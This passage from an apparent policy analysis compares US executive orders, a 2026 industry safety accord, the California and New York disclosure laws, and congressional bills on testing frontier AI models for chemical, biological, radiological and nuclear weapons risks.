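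This was a stronger intervention than anything Biden's order allowed on the basis of test results. It also makes sharing models less voluntary in practice, because a company deciding whether to share its next model knows that the government has already made a competitor withdraw two. That may be why the companies cooperated before the framework existed, although they also had other reasons, such as federal contracts and a wish to avoid legislation.

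It is unclear whether officials could do the same to a model that was dangerous in biology. American export rules already restrict goods and technology intended for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs, but those restrictions generally depend on where an item is going and what the exporter knows about its use. That makes them easier to apply to a shipment of laboratory equipment than to a chatbot with millions of anonymous customers.

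An improvised intervention also has drawbacks that a written rule would reduce. A developer can't prepare for a threshold it first learns about from a government order, and outsiders can't tell whether officials would treat two equally dangerous models alike.

### A new name and an industry accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed another AI order. Its purpose, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), is to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Compton (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is now the preferred term in federal documents. The name change doesn't give anyone new CBRN testing duties.

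The accord that companies signed that day has more substance. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also counts six. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, though both have safety frameworks.

According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said companies will review risks internally, bring in outside auditors and evaluators, and have their boards independently examine the auditors' reports. He called the accord a start. It is voluntary (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

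None of the commitments Zuckerberg described is specific to CBRN weapons or any other danger. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own policy, they could approve an OpenAI or Anthropic model without seeing a nuclear or radiological test, because neither company's voluntary policy has a threshold for those weapons. If they also judge whether the policy is adequate, the audits could be a real improvement on self-assessment by companies.

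The federal measures since January 2025 compare as follows:

| Measure | Subject | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2025 | Review of Biden's AI policies | Not mentioned |
| Order of May 2025 | Biological research and DNA screening | Biological risks, but not from AI models |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommendations to agencies | All four domains, with CAISI leading the tests |
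| Order 14409, June 2026 | Cybersecurity, including tests of AI models | Not mentioned |
| Order of September 2026 | The official term for AI | No reported provision |
| Accord of September 2026 | Internal reviews, audits and board oversight | Not among the commitments Zuckerberg described |

The Action Plan is the only one of these documents that calls for an agency to test AI models for CBRN risks. It is a list of recommendations, which a later plan could drop without any change in the law.

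### The argument over voluntary testing

The administration argues that the private sector leads in AI and that the government should work with it instead of holding it back. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June order contrasts this partnership with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made a similar argument when the administration presented the accord.

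The contrast with Biden's order is exaggerated, since that order required companies to report results but not to run tests or wait for approval. A better argument for voluntary testing is that a company that doesn't fear punishment may let officials see more, including early versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Officials can also replace a voluntary test when a better one exists, while a test written into law might stay there for years. Voluntary testing has also outlasted the reporting requirement in Biden's order.

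The Congressional Research Service identified ways the June order could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or a review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive model details on federal computer systems also gives attackers a new target. The order provides no funding and relies on existing budgets.

If nine of ten frontier developers volunteer, the tests may cover less than nine-tenths of the danger, because the tenth may have stayed away for the same reasons that it has weak safeguards, and an attacker needs only one suitable model. The Chinese developers of leading open-weight models are unlikely to take part, since the framework relies on companies being willing to deal with the US government. A compulsory American test would also be hard to apply to them.

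In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) argues that AI biosecurity needs clear triggers for action before a crisis, as well as voluntary safeguards. The June order lacks such a trigger, because a developer whose model crosses its threshold is only invited to share the model. A trigger would require a specific action after a finding. For example, if government testers found that a model substantially raised novices' success at a set of laboratory tasks, the developer would have to show that its safeguards worked before it could release the model.

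Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4 showed that a fixed cutoff can let a worrying result pass. But officials could start with modest consequences, such as a second test or a briefing for health agencies, so that a false alarm would do little harm.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, by a Harvard group (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), discusses "critical gaps" in dealing with the biological risks of general-purpose models, but treats these models as one of four areas of prevention, alongside biological data, specialized AI tools, and the screening of DNA orders together with laboratory regulation. Most of the report is about detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering after prevention fails.

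That balance seems sensible. Better detection would help against attackers who used a foreign open-weight model or no AI at all, and against natural epidemics. Testing would still be useful, because a test before release costs much less than an epidemic, and knowing what models can do helps a government decide which defenses to build first.

### State laws that require disclosure

California and New York have gone further than the federal government. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same compute threshold as in Biden's order. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk", which includes expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths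 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

When they release a new frontier model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how much outside evaluators took part. A delay like the one in publishing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report would probably now break the law, with a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a standard for the tests or require a model to pass them, but unlike any current federal measure, it both names all four kinds of weapon and is binding.

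New York's law also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report a serious incident within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Trump signed an order that month aimed at what the White House calls an inconsistent and costly patchwork of state rules. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the two disclosure laws stand unless a court or Congress overturns them. In March 2026 the administration published its framework for federal legislation. EY traces the framework to the December order's promise of "minimally burdensome" regulation.

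Companies can fairly complain about having to follow 50 different laws, but the complaint is weaker here because New York moved toward California's rules, and a company can largely reuse the same documents. The main developers also already publish most of this information to comply with their own policies or the EU's Code.

### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is a discussion draft of more than 250 pages, which two House members, one from each party, released in the same week as the June order. EY's summary lists mandatory third-party audits, transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. *The Great American AI Act*, from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, refers to weighing a model's expected benefits against its "catastrophic risks". Mandatory outside audits would go beyond both the California law and the September accord. The audits' effect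 on CBRN testing would depend largely on whether auditors had to examine the tests themselves and whether they could see unpublished results.

A Senate bill would put the government in charge of the testing. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department evaluation program before release, and would fine those that released a system without complying at least $1 million a day. The department is a good choice for nuclear risks because its NNSA already has specialists with security clearances, and its national laboratories also study biology. The program would still need to hire many people, and companies would object to having to go through a government office before every major launch.

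The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act as another bill that would require testing before release. The bill addresses discrimination by algorithms, so it would do little to reveal whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The voluntary tests in Order 14409 also leave out CBRN risks.

California's disclosure rule is narrow, but it requires the largest developers to explain publicly how they assess CBRN risk. If Congress overrode that rule and replaced it with cyber testing alone, developers would have fewer legal duties on biological weapons than they have now.
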